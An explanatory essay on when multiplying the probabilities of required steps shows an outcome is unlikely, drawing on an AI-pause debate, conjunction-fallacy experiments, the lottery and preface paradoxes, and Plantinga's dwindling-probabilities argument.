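# When a Long List of Required Steps Shows That Preventing a Catastrophe Is Unlikely, and When It Misleads

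## What the argument says and how its arithmetic works

A chain argument lists the conditions an outcome requires, assigns each a probability, and multiplies them to get the probability of the outcome. Doubters often use one when the outcome is the prevention of a catastrophe. They break a prevention scenario, a course of events by which people avert the catastrophe, into steps. For example, a government must notice the danger, then act in time, then persuade other governments. Each step is uncertain, so the product of a dozen probabilities is usually tiny, and the doubters conclude that prevention is close to impossible.

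An argument of this kind appeared in 2023 in the comments on Matthew Barnett's essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, part of a *Debate series* on pausing AI development at the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Barnett (2023) estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society will impose an open-ended legal restriction on advanced AI that delays its spread by more than ten years, though he thought such a pause would probably do more harm than good. One reader objected that the chance of a worldwide pause was below 1 percent, and then that it was zero, because China and Russia would refuse and their nuclear arsenals meant nobody could force them.

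Barnett answered with a list of people who have reasons to fear AI, among them workers who expect to lose their jobs, environmentalists and cultural conservatives. The critic replied that ten parties could compete in AI even under sanctions: the European Union, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Canada, Japan and Taiwan. The critic gave each a 20 percent chance of deciding to pause and calculated the chance that all ten would do so as 0.2 to the tenth power, "a number that's basically 0". That is about one in ten million.

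A commenter in the same thread replied that the ten decisions are correlated. Every government has access to the facts that would make it want a pause, such as the difficulty of controlling AI, and most people dislike the idea of a powerful influence that nobody can control. Interest in a pause should therefore rise and fall in all ten places together. The critic had already allowed that peer pressure might link the decisions, but had argued that the more parties pause, the more a lone holdout stands to gain, up to and including control of the planet. The critic now added that people worried about their jobs make up a different share of each country and would have to be the majority in all ten. Where the public has no vote, a ruling committee would need its own, different reason to hold back.

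The two sides were estimating slightly different things. The critic meant a worldwide halt, with an enforced agreement between states to stop or limit the most advanced AI development. Barnett's definition asks for a delay of more than ten years and does not mention unanimity. On longer pauses, he agrees with the critic more than their figures suggest. His essay grants that without strong global coordination any nation could defect and grow enormously rich, and in the comments he accepts that one successful defector is enough to defeat a pause.

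### Three terms and a theorem

A necessary condition is something without which the outcome cannot happen. Tsun's *Independence*, a chapter of course notes on probability, describes a small network in which a message can travel from A to D through either B or C. If the route through B were the only one, a working link between A and B would be necessary for the message to arrive. Because the message can also go through C, that link is useful but not necessary.

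Conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. It equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the assumed event. Durham University's lecture notes *Conditional probability and independence* give the example of a fair die. The probability of an odd score is one half, but it rises to two thirds if the score is at most 3, because two of the three possible scores (1, 2 and 3) are odd.

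Two events are independent when learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. One card in thirteen is an ace, both in the whole deck and among the red cards, so knowing that a card is red does not change the chance that it is an ace. The chance that two independent events both happen is the product of their probabilities, so the chance of drawing a red ace is 1/2 × 1/13 = 1/26. Successive cards drawn from one deck without replacement are not independent. In an example from the course notes *Conditional Probability*, drawing ten red cards leaves 16 red cards among the remaining 42, so the chance that the next card is red drops from one half to 38 percent.

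That is roughly how the critic saw the holdouts, with each party that pauses making the next less likely to follow. According to the reply about shared motives, each pause makes the next more likely. Neither side believed the decisions were independent, but the tenth power of 0.2 is the right figure only if they are, or if the two effects happen to cancel.

The number of conditions for independence grows quickly with the number of events. Tsun defines a collection of events as independent if the product rule holds for every subset, which for ten governments means 1,024 equations, eleven of them trivial. Checking only pairs is not enough, as the Durham University notes show with two coin tosses and three events: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two coins match. Any two of these events are independent, but if the first two both happen, the third is certain.

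The chain rule covers all cases, independent or not. It is the theorem that the probability of several events all happening is the product of each one's probability given those before it. For three events, with the upright bar standing for "given":

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Tsun illustrates the chain rule with the chance that the top three cards of a shuffled deck are the ace of spades, the ten of clubs and the four of diamonds, in that order. The probability is 1/52 × 1/51 × 1/50, or one in 132,600. The denominators shrink because each probability is calculated with the earlier cards already removed. The proof needs only the definition of conditional probability, applied repeatedly to split off the last event from those before it. The events can be taken in any order. Ten conditions have 3,628,800 possible orders, and all of them must give the same product, so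 a forecaster can compare orders to check whether a set of figures is consistent.

A game in the Durham University notes can show what happens when the probabilities being multiplied are not conditional. A player enters a room that holds a goblin with probability 3/8. A goblin carries a club with probability 1/4, and a goblin with a club wounds the player with probability 1/2. Nothing else can wound the player. The chance of a wound is therefore 3/8 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/64, about 4.7 percent. Suppose someone instead multiplies the overall chances of meeting a goblin (3/8), meeting an armed goblin (3/32) and being wounded (3/64). The result is about 0.16 percent, which is too low by a factor of about 28. Each of the three figures is correct before the player opens the door, but multiplying them counts the uncertainty about the goblin three times and the uncertainty about the club twice.

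### How fast the product falls

The table gives the chance that every step succeeds when each has the same chance, given success in the steps before it.

| Chance of each step | Six steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0064% | 0.00001% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 26% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 74% | 60% |

A plan that needs ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, fails about nine times in ten, even though most people would call each step likely. To have even odds overall, the plan needs a chance of about 93 percent at each step. For the ten-party calculation to reach 10 percent, the bottom of Barnett's range, each government would need a 79 percent chance of agreeing once those before it had agreed.

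### The premises

Written out in full, a chain argument against prevention runs as follows.

1. Every condition on the list is necessary for prevention.
2. Each probability assumes that all the earlier conditions hold.
3. Each probability is accurate.
4. The list does not change, and there is only one attempt.

Therefore the chance of prevention is no higher than the product of the probabilities.

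The conclusion includes "no higher than" because the first premise makes every condition necessary. Prevention can happen only if all of them hold, so it cannot be more probable than their joint success. A condition that the author forgot can only lower the chance further, but including one that isn't necessary makes the calculated upper limit too low. The critic had doubts about one of the ten, writing that Russia "maybe doesn't belong in the list", and dropping it multiplies the result by five. The result also depends on how the actors are counted. Another comment in the thread pointed out that the Western and Chinese alliance systems already cover the majority. If the decision really lay with two blocs, at the same 20 percent each, the answer would be 4 percent.

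The premises do not include independence because the second one makes it unnecessary: figures that already assume earlier success can be multiplied, however closely the conditions are related. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for the misuse of such chains, puts this requirement first. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes him as saying that a forecaster considering a later stage has to assume every earlier stage succeeded. In the ten-party calculation, the figure for Taiwan should therefore be the chance that Taiwan pauses when the United States, China and seven others already have. If, for illustration, the first party has a 20 percent chance and each later one 80 percent, the product is 2.7 percent, which is 262,144 times the critic's figure. If instead the critic is right that the temptation to hold out keeps growing and outweighs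 everything else, the later figures should be below 20 percent, and one in ten million is too high. The thread never reached figures for the later governments, though the whole disagreement depends on them.

Small errors in the separate probabilities compound into a large one when they lean the same way. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how to make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into many sub-events and setting each probability slightly too low. The product is bound to be very small, and the argument looks persuasive because people tend to find middling probabilities reasonable. If the right figure for each step is 90 percent and the forecaster writes 80, a ten-step chain understates the chance of success by a factor of about three, and a twenty-step chain by a factor of about ten. If some estimates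 are too low and others too high, the errors partly cancel.

As for the fourth premise, Tsun gives the formula for a system that works as long as any one of its components does. If n independent components each work with probability p, the system works with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula applies to separate attempts at one goal. A chain of ten steps at 80 percent each succeeds 10.7 percent of the time, but three independent attempts at the whole chain produce at least one success 29 percent of the time. Real attempts at a treaty would hardly be independent, and some catastrophes leave nobody to try again, so repetition may help much less than that. The list of steps can also change along the way. Barnett recalls that Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident began as a three-month measure and became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in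 the country. A list of conditions that began with "the government agrees to a permanent ban" would have left out that path.

The chain rule is a theorem, so anyone who accepts all four premises has to accept the conclusion, however small the number. Someone who finds the result absurd has to say which premise is false, and objecting that long products are always small is not enough.

### Conjunctive and disjunctive models

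People also use the same form to argue that a catastrophe is unlikely. They list everything that would have to go wrong, assign each item a probability, and multiply. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an explanatory entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a risk model conjunctive when several conditions must all hold for the disaster to happen, and disjunctive when any one of them is enough. The disaster is at most as probable as the least probable condition in a conjunctive model, and at least as probable as the most probable condition in a disjunctive one. The entry's example of a conjunctive model is Joseph Carlsmith's account of existential risk from power-seeking AI, in which six conditions must all be true for the catastrophe to occur. Nate Soares models the risk from artificial general intelligence disjunctively.

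If prevention needs ten successes, a single failure is enough for disaster, so a chain argument against prevention is a disjunctive model of disaster. With ten steps at 80 percent each, it puts the chance of disaster at 89.3 percent. Anyone who gives that figure is committed to the claim that each of the ten failures would cause disaster by itself. This claim restates the first premise, which sounds much stronger in this form.

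Both kinds of model are simplifications, as the entry acknowledges, because a disaster might require either two conditions together or a third alone. Tsun's network also combines required steps with alternatives. If each of its four links works half the time, independently of the others, the route through B is open 25 percent of the time, and the message gets through by at least one route 43.75 percent of the time. A chain argument that listed only the two links on the route through B would have the right probability for each link but would miss three of every seven successes.

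## The conjunction fallacy and the opposite error

People rarely multiply probabilities when they judge a scenario with several parts. They judge it as a whole, and often think it more probable than its parts allow. In the plainest cases they commit the conjunction fallacy, which means judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. This is always a mistake, because whenever both things happen, each of them happens. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems and found the error among both beginners and experts.

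Their best-known problem is about a fictional woman, Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and social justice as a student, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist, 85 percent chose the feminist bank teller.

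The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case their answer was not a mistake. That reading makes less sense when people rate each statement on a scale, so Tversky and Kahneman had 119 other students do so, from 1 to 9, and 82 percent still rated the feminist bank teller higher. Statistical training helped when the comparison was easy to see. In the rating task, 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error. But when the two statements appeared in a list of eight, 85 percent of doctoral students in decision science made it, compared with 89 percent of undergraduates who had not studied statistics. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed these problems to produce the error, so the percentages do not show how often people make it in ordinary life.

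A test with professional forecasters is closer to the arguments about catastrophe. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. Each forecaster saw only one version, as Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, so nobody could have read the shorter one as "suspension but no invasion".

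The two averages contradict each other, but the study cannot show which is wrong. Forecasters who read about Poland may have rated the combination too high, or those who judged the suspension alone may have rated it too low because they could not think of anything that would cause it. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both errors. Neither event happened in 1983, but that hardly helps to choose between 0.14 and 0.47 percent.

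### The dispute over wording

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer doubted that most of these answers were errors. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) reports an experiment in which 18 students in Munich answered the Linda problem and then explained the word "probability" to an imaginary person with limited German. Fifteen of the students broke the conjunction rule. Of the 39 paraphrases the group produced, only seven had a mathematical meaning, and the most common was "possibility". Someone who thinks the question is which description fits the evidence can choose the feminist bank teller without breaking any law of probability. People have reason to read the question that way, because the description of Linda would be pointless if the question were only about a rule of arithmetic.

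Hertwig and Gigerenzer then asked 20 other students how many of 200 women like Linda would fit each description, and nobody broke the rule. Tversky and Kahneman had already seen a weaker version of this effect. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of respondents gave the higher figure to the combination. That fell to 25 percent when they asked for a count out of 100 men instead, and to 11 percent when respondents also estimated the number of men over 55 first. Tversky and Kahneman thought this was because counting makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought the main reason was that "how many" has only one meaning. They also attributed nearly half of the improvement in the Linda problem to the switch from ranking the statements to estimating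 numbers.

Kahneman and Tversky had already argued in a 1996 reply to Gigerenzer that people who judge both descriptions can compare them and so notice the rule. When they had one group estimate the number of bank tellers and another the number of "bank tellers and active feminists", the second group's estimate was again higher. Hertwig objected in 1997 that "and" can also join two groups, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". Students in his own experiment estimated that, of 1,000 such women, an average of 132 were bank tellers, 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", and only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

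Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*, asked separate groups to estimate how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description. Hertwig predicted that the clumsy but clear phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" would remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. With Hertwig's phrase, the effect disappeared when participants judged nothing else about Linda, but it was present when they also judged other items, such as how many of the women were high school teachers. Kahneman suspected that people analyse a description more carefully when they have nothing to compare it with.

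In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment online with 1,032 people. They left out the other items, which made the test as favorable as possible to Hertwig's prediction, but the effect appeared with both phrases.

| Average count out of 100 people like Linda | Bank tellers | "and" feminists | "and are" feminists |
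|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, one other item | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, no other items | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, five other items | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, no other items | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

The replication failed for a second character, James, the rebellious son of a musician and a painter. Participants estimated that 18.4 in 100 such people were Republicans and that 15.2 were Republicans and artists, so their estimates did not show the fallacy. Mellers and colleagues had also had mixed results with James. The wording therefore accounts for part of the famous 85 percent, and the effect depends considerably on the content, but ambiguity about "and" does not fully explain it. The relevant results for a rescue plan are those from separate groups, because someone who hears a single story about how a catastrophe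 is averted has no shorter version to compare it with.

### What produces the error

Tversky and Kahneman attribute the Linda result to representativeness, the habit of judging how probable a description is by how well it fits a stereotype. A feminist bank teller resembles Linda more than a bank teller does. When they left out Linda's description and mentioned only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

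The diplomatic case needs a different account, because it links a cause to its effect. Tversky and Kahneman tested such links with Mr. F., a man picked at random from the health survey. When they asked whether it was more probable that Mr. F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55, 58 percent chose the combination. When the combination instead paired Mr. F.'s heart attack with an unrelated man, Mr. G., being over 55, the two separate probabilities were unchanged, but the rate fell to 29 percent. They suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the higher conditional figure raises their estimate for the combination. In the health survey, people who made the error put the combination at 45 percent on average, still below the 59 percent that others gave for the chance of a heart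 attack given an age over 55.

Another explanation is that people average the parts instead of multiplying them. In the experiment with one other item, Mellers and colleagues also had a group estimate the number of feminists, which came to 58.1. The midpoint between that and the 24.6 bank tellers is about 41, close to the estimate of 39.9 for "and". The 2021 figures fit less well. The midpoint for Linda is 34 but the estimate was 18.8, so the average would have to give far more weight to the less likely part. For James, the estimate for the combination was lower than the estimates for both parts, which an average cannot be, though the gap was small enough to be chance. Tversky and Kahneman also had a counterexample, in which they told 96 students about a runner whose best mile this season took 4:06. 48 percent thought he was more likely to both run a fast second half and finish in under four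 minutes than to do either.

Averaging does explain errors where no stereotype is involved. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had people estimate the chance of drawing certain marbles from boxes. Participants noticed the different proportions in the boxes, which they would have ignored if they were judging by resemblance alone, but they still made conjunction errors. More experience with the single events brought their estimates for combinations closer to the true probabilities, but the estimates stayed too high. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a paper on number sense and probability judgment, combines a weighted average with a second mechanism, how strongly the evidence supports the combined claim.

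Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, assume that people reason by the laws of probability, but with random noise. In their model, people estimate a probability by recalling cases and sometimes misread a case as its opposite. These errors raise estimates of low probabilities and lower estimates of high ones. If people misread one case in ten, they will on average judge a 5 percent probability to be 14 percent and a 95 percent probability to be 86 percent. Noise alone can sometimes lead people to judge a combination more probable than one of its parts. But if both judgments were equally noisy, this would happen less than half the time, so explaining rates of 80 percent or more requires a further assumption, such as that combinations are harder to judge and their estimates therefore noisier.

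None of these explanations covers every result. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) had already concluded that people use different strategies in different situations, which still seems the safest reading.

### Marbles and plans

Nobody knows the true probability that Linda is a bank teller, but the odds of a gamble can be calculated, so an experimenter can see in which direction people err. *On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973) describes an experiment in which people chose between betting on one simple event and betting on a series of them. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) gives the details. The simple bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, a 50 percent chance. Most people preferred to bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting the marble back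 each time, which has a 48 percent chance (0.9 to the seventh power). But most preferred the simple bet to drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red, which has a 52 percent chance.

People therefore overestimated the chance that many things would all happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. Each mistake lowered their chance of winning by only two percentage points, and a choice between bets does not show how far off someone's estimate is. Tversky and Kahneman attribute both mistakes to anchoring, in which people start from the probability of a single draw, 90 or 10 percent, and adjust too little.

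They then applied this to planning. An undertaking such as developing a new product usually succeeds only if a series of events all occur, so people who overestimate the probability of such a series will be too optimistic that a plan will succeed or finish on time. A nuclear reactor or a human body, by contrast, breaks down if any essential component fails, so people will tend to underestimate the danger.

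That supports the doubters about any particular rescue plan, since people who judge a ten-step plan by feel will probably be too hopeful. But when any of several plans could prevent the catastrophe, only one has to work, and people underestimate how likely such events are. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very commonly judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two, and not because they take it to mean "A or B, but not both". The same person could easily be too confident in a favourite treaty and too pessimistic about whether any plan will work.

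Multiplying the probabilities corrects the mistake about the seven marbles. But Bar-Hillel had fixed the contents of the bag, so the 90 percent was known exactly, and it stayed at 90 percent because people put each marble back. A forecaster who writes 90 percent beside "the other governments agree" has to estimate that number.

### One plan, told as a story and as a list

Suppose a plan to avert a catastrophe has ten steps, each with a true 95 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The plan then has a 60 percent chance of working. Someone might present it as a story in which a frightening accident brings the leaders of the main powers to a meeting, they agree on a treaty, and inspections follow. Each event makes the next seem natural, and a listener may well conclude that the plan can hardly fail. If the plan is instead a list with a space for a probability beside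 each step, the reader may consider one doubtful step at a time. A reader who cautiously writes 80 percent in every space gets an 11 percent chance for the whole plan.

The story produces an estimate that is too high because the listener judges it as a whole, by how coherent it is rather than how probable. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of itemised steps cannot commit this conjunction fallacy, because a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. Any error is then in the individual probabilities, and multiplying them will not reveal it. The ten entries of 20 percent in the calculation about a worldwide AI pause are consistent with the laws of probability, but that is not evidence that any of them is right.

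Both errors can come from confusing the same two quantities. With a story, people judge how likely each event is given the one before and treat that as the chance of the whole sequence. With a list, they may do the reverse and estimate the chance of a late step as things look today, instead of assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. This counts the earlier doubts again, as in the game with the goblin and the club.

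Noise in a forecaster's estimates can also produce both errors. If it turns each 95 percent into 86, the estimated probability of the ten-step plan is 22 percent instead of 60, while a story whose true probability is 5 percent is rated at 14. A list can also give too high an estimate, as the same noise would if the true chance of each step were 5 percent. Decades of experiments support the claim that people overrate stories, while the case that lists mislead rests more on arithmetic, together with experiments on splitting an event into parts.

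Knowing about the Linda problem can make a reader less alert to the error in the list. The reader has learned to distrust plausible stories, so when the product of many probabilities is one in a million and seems absurdly small, they may attribute that reaction to the conjunction fallacy. Someone who proposes 95 percent for a step sounds like the people who got the Linda problem wrong. Adding an eleventh condition looks more rigorous, since every added detail makes a scenario less probable.

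But the rule that added detail lowers probability applies to the scenario, and the reader wants to know about the outcome. If an invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations has a probability of 0.47 percent, then a break in relations from any cause has a probability of at least 0.47 percent. In the same way, the probability of a detailed prevention scenario is a lower limit on the probability of prevention. Tversky and Kahneman warn against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities, but they recommend them for setting bounds and for showing that an outcome is feasible. The doubter treats the same small number as an upper limit. In doing so, the doubter assumes that every step is necessary, and experiments on the conjunction fallacy provide no evidence about that assumption.

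## Whether confidence in each step carries over to the whole

A person can have good reason to expect each step of a plan to succeed without having good reason to expect the whole plan to succeed. The philosopher Henry Kyburg gave an example in 1961, now known as the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 percent chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. But anyone who puts those thousand beliefs together believes that no ticket will win, which is false. Kyburg's solution was to give up the rule that someone who reasonably believes each of several things can always reasonably believe that they are all true.

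The chain rule shows why confidence that each ticket will lose doesn't carry over to all of them losing. Ticket 1 loses with probability 999/1,000. If it does, ticket 2 loses with probability 998/999, and the probability keeps falling until only two tickets remain and the next has an even chance of losing. If that one loses, the last ticket must win, so the final factor is zero, and so is the probability that every ticket loses.

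In 1965, David Makinson described a similar problem with ordinary beliefs, called the preface paradox. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Both attitudes are reasonable, though the statements and the preface cannot all be true. If the book makes 300 independent statements, each 99 percent likely to be right, the chance that it contains no mistake is 4.9 percent.

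How much confidence is lost depends on how the possible errors are related. Take a thousand claims, each 99.9 percent probable. If they are that each ticket in a thousand-ticket lottery with one winner will lose, they cannot all be true. If they are that one ticket will lose in each of a thousand separate lotteries of this kind, the chance that all are true is 37 percent. If a historian copied them all from a chronicle that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance is 99.9 percent. The separate probabilities only set limits on the chance that every step succeeds. That chance can be no higher than the lowest of them, and no lower than 100 percent minus the sum of the chances of failure. For ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance when considered separately, it could be anywhere from 0 to 90 percent.

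### Proving a claim one element at a time

L. Jonathan Cohen raised the same problem about courts in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). In a civil case in England or the United States, the claimant usually has to show that each element of the claim is more probable than not. Suppose the claimant must show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury, and the evidence makes each 60 percent probable. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 36 percent, so the claim is probably false even though the claimant has proved each element.

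A court could instead require the whole claim to be more probable than not. The claimant would then need a probability of about 71 percent for each of two independent elements, or 84 percent for each of four, so claims that the law happened to divide into more parts would be harder to win. Cohen concluded that legal proof does not follow the ordinary rules of probability. Ronald Allen, a scholar of evidence law, has argued that courts compare the parties' rival accounts. In this example, the claimant's account, at 36 percent, is more probable than any single alternative (24, 24 and 16 percent). But the defendant is not liable under any of the alternatives, and their combined probability is 64 percent.

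The problem is smaller when the elements are closely connected. If carelessness is nearly always the cause of that kind of injury, the second element might be 90 percent probable given the first, and the whole claim would be 54 percent probable.

### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

The best-known use of a long product of probabilities in philosophy is about religion, though the dispute over it is mostly about how to reason. In *Revelation* (1992), Richard Swinburne argued from historical evidence that the central claims of Christianity are probably true. Alvin Plantinga, himself a Christian, objected in "Why Necessary?", a section of *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), that such a case cannot support real belief. He wanted to show that faith needs a source other than historical research.

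Plantinga introduces the method with an example about who will be at a party. Paul is 90 percent likely to be there, and Eleonore is 90 percent likely to be there if Paul is, so her chance is at least 81 percent. Vonnie has an 80 percent chance of being there if Eleonore is, and Jim has a 95 percent chance if Vonnie is. Plantinga multiplies these probabilities and concludes that Jim's chance is at least 61.6 percent. He then does the same for the historical argument, using figures he considers generous.

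| Step, given the background knowledge and the steps above | Plantinga's figure |
|---|---|
| God exists | 90–100% |
| God would make some revelation to humankind | 90–100% |
| Jesus's teachings can sensibly be extended to the central Christian claims | 70–90% |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 60–80% |
| God endorsed his teachings by raising him | 90% |
| The extension of those teachings is true | 70–90% |

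The low ends of the ranges multiply to 21 percent and the midpoints to 36 percent, which Plantinga reports as at least 35. He admits that it is "ludicrous" to put exact numbers on such things, but thinks somewhat higher ones would not change the result much. The high ends give 58 percent. Even that would not be enough for him to believe the conclusion, because he does not think people should believe whatever is more probable than not. If he knew only that a coin was weighted towards heads, he would suspect, but not believe, that the next toss would land heads.

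Plantinga's main complaint is that people who argue this way show that a step is probable and then treat it as known when they move on to the next. He illustrates the mistake with a die. The die will probably not land on one, and the same is true of every other number, so someone who treated all six conclusions as known would have ruled out every possible result. The historian therefore has to multiply the probabilities of the steps, and Plantinga calls the resulting drop in probability the principle of dwindling probabilities.

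### Whether the product is a minimum

Plantinga says "at least" because Eleonore might come to the party without Paul. Suppose each guest after Paul has a 50 percent chance of coming if the previous guest stays away. Eleonore's chance of coming is then 86 percent, Vonnie's is 76 percent, and Jim's is 84 percent, well above the 61.6 percent that Plantinga gets for Jim by multiplying.

Swinburne (2004), in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, complains that Plantinga acknowledges that the conclusion could be true even if some of the steps are false, but then draws no consequence from this. God might, for instance, have endorsed only the teaching of the church that Jesus founded, even if that teaching was not a sensible extension of what Jesus taught. Plantinga's product of 36 percent is the probability that the conclusion and every intermediate step are true. It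 is therefore a minimum for the conclusion alone, but his advice to remain agnostic treats it as roughly the actual probability. Arithmetically, his midpoint figures allow the conclusion any probability from 36 percent to 95 percent, his midpoint for the existence of God.

However, the conclusion does require some of the steps. The existence of God and the resurrection are central Christian claims, as Swinburne grants for the resurrection. *In Defense of Dwindling Probability*, a blog post on the dispute, accepts Swinburne's logic but replies that it makes no difference when a claim can be reached by only one route. If the conclusion requires every step, the product is its exact probability.

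Swinburne also denies that a long chain of steps must have a low overall probability. Suppose someone draws 90 of 100 widgets at random and all are red. He thinks 90 percent would be a reasonable estimate of the chance that all 100 are red. For that to be right, the conditional probabilities that each of the ten remaining widgets is red must average nearly 99 percent. A rule from the mathematician Laplace gives almost the same answer. If every possible number of red widgets was equally likely at the start, the next widget is red with probability 91/92, the one after that with probability 92/93 if the previous one was red, and so on up to 100/101. The product is 91/101, or 90.1 percent. Each red widget is evidence that the next will be red, whereas each losing ticket in Kyburg's lottery makes the next more likely to win.

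William Lane Craig, another philosopher of religion, makes a similar point about an object in the constellation Cygnus. Astronomers use six hypotheses to conclude that the object is a black hole, including the general theory of relativity and an estimate of the object's mass. If each were 90 percent probable, the probability of all six would be only 53 percent, yet most astronomers are confident of the conclusion. Craig concludes that Plantinga's reasoning must be faulty, but the example may only show that 90 percent is too low for those hypotheses, given everything astronomers have observed.

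### Evidence for the last step

Timothy McGrew's objection is about evidence that bears directly on a late step. Suppose a reliable friend sends a photograph of Jim at the party. Jim is then almost certainly there, even if it was doubtful that Paul would come. The photograph is also evidence about the earlier steps. With the illustrative figures above, learning that Jim is there raises the chance that Vonnie is there from 76 to 86 percent.

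A claim's prior probability is its probability before particular evidence is considered, and its posterior probability is its probability afterwards. Timothy McGrew (2004), in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?*, argued that Plantinga had misunderstood the structure of the historical case. According to McGrew, Plantinga used the prior probability of God's existence, based on general background knowledge, to limit the posterior probability of the resurrection given all the testimony. But testimony that supports the resurrection also supports the existence of a God who could bring it about, so the probabilities of both can rise above that prior. Swinburne makes the same point and says that his book introduced new historical evidence at each stage, though he concedes that he did not set this out in terms of probability.

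In *Historical Arguments and Dwindling Probabilities*, Plantinga (2006) replied with an agnostic who gives the existence of God a 50 percent chance. Even if the resurrection is 99.99 percent probable given that God exists, and almost impossible otherwise, the agnostic must give the resurrection a probability of about 50 percent. Plantinga concluded that one must first settle how probable God's existence is, or at least show that it is reasonably probable. Timothy and Lydia McGrew answered him in the same journal issue with *On the Historical Argument* (2006). Lydia McGrew later wrote in *Pure philosophy of religion* (2010) that the agnostic's 50 percent limits the probability of the resurrection only if the agnostic has already counted the testimony, or refuses to let it change that estimate.

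Plantinga's arithmetic is correct for any fixed body of evidence. A claim can't be more probable than something it entails, so nobody can consistently give the resurrection a probability of 95 percent and the existence of God 50 percent. The McGrews accept this. They object to estimating the probability that God exists without the testimony and then treating that estimate as final. Craig writes that Plantinga agreed with McGrew's analysis and was objecting only to how Swinburne had first presented his case. That is hard to reconcile with Lydia McGrew's account, in which Plantinga was still making the same mistake in their last exchange.

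Thomas Crisp tried to repair the argument in 2009. He accepted that new evidence can raise both probabilities, but pointed out that the evidence must then be much more likely if God exists than if not. Starting from 50 percent, evidence that is twice as likely if a claim is true raises the claim's probability to 67 percent, and evidence that is a hundred times as likely raises it to 99 percent. Crisp saw no principled way to say how likely the testimony would be if some god or other existed, so he doubted that the ratio was large. Lydia McGrew replied with an example in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018). She imagines that she has never heard of Croatia, and a man named Ante Tiric e-mails her from there with questions about philosophy. She has no idea how likely any Croatian would be to write to her, but she can still reasonably conclude that he exists, and therefore that some Croatian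 does.

The example shows that people can judge evidence for a specific claim without first working out how it bears on a more general one. The strength of the testimony in the disputed case depends on how well fraud, hallucination or another natural explanation would account for it. McGrew thinks such explanations account for it very poorly, and complains that Crisp never examined them. A rule about multiplying probabilities can't settle this disagreement, because it is about history.

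### An argument as strong as its weakest link

The philosopher John Pollock rejected the idea that confidence dwindles as an argument gets longer. In *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995), he defended the weakest-link principle, that a conclusion is as well supported as the weakest premise or inference behind it. He argued that if support worked like probability, people could hardly ever justify a conclusion that rests on many premises, although they reason this way all the time.

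The standard objection is that the principle gives the wrong odds. It gives the claim that all 300 of Makinson's statements are true the same 99 percent support as each statement alone. An author who bet at those odds that the book contained no mistakes would lose about nineteen times in twenty. The lottery looks even worse for Pollock, but he answered that the thousand beliefs conflict with the knowledge that one ticket will win, so none of them is justified. He could also reply that the strength of a justification is not a probability, but then a forecaster could not use the principle to estimate how likely a plan is to work. As a rule about probability, the weakest link gives only an upper limit on the plan's chance of success. The plan reaches that limit when all the other steps are sure to succeed whenever the least likely one does.

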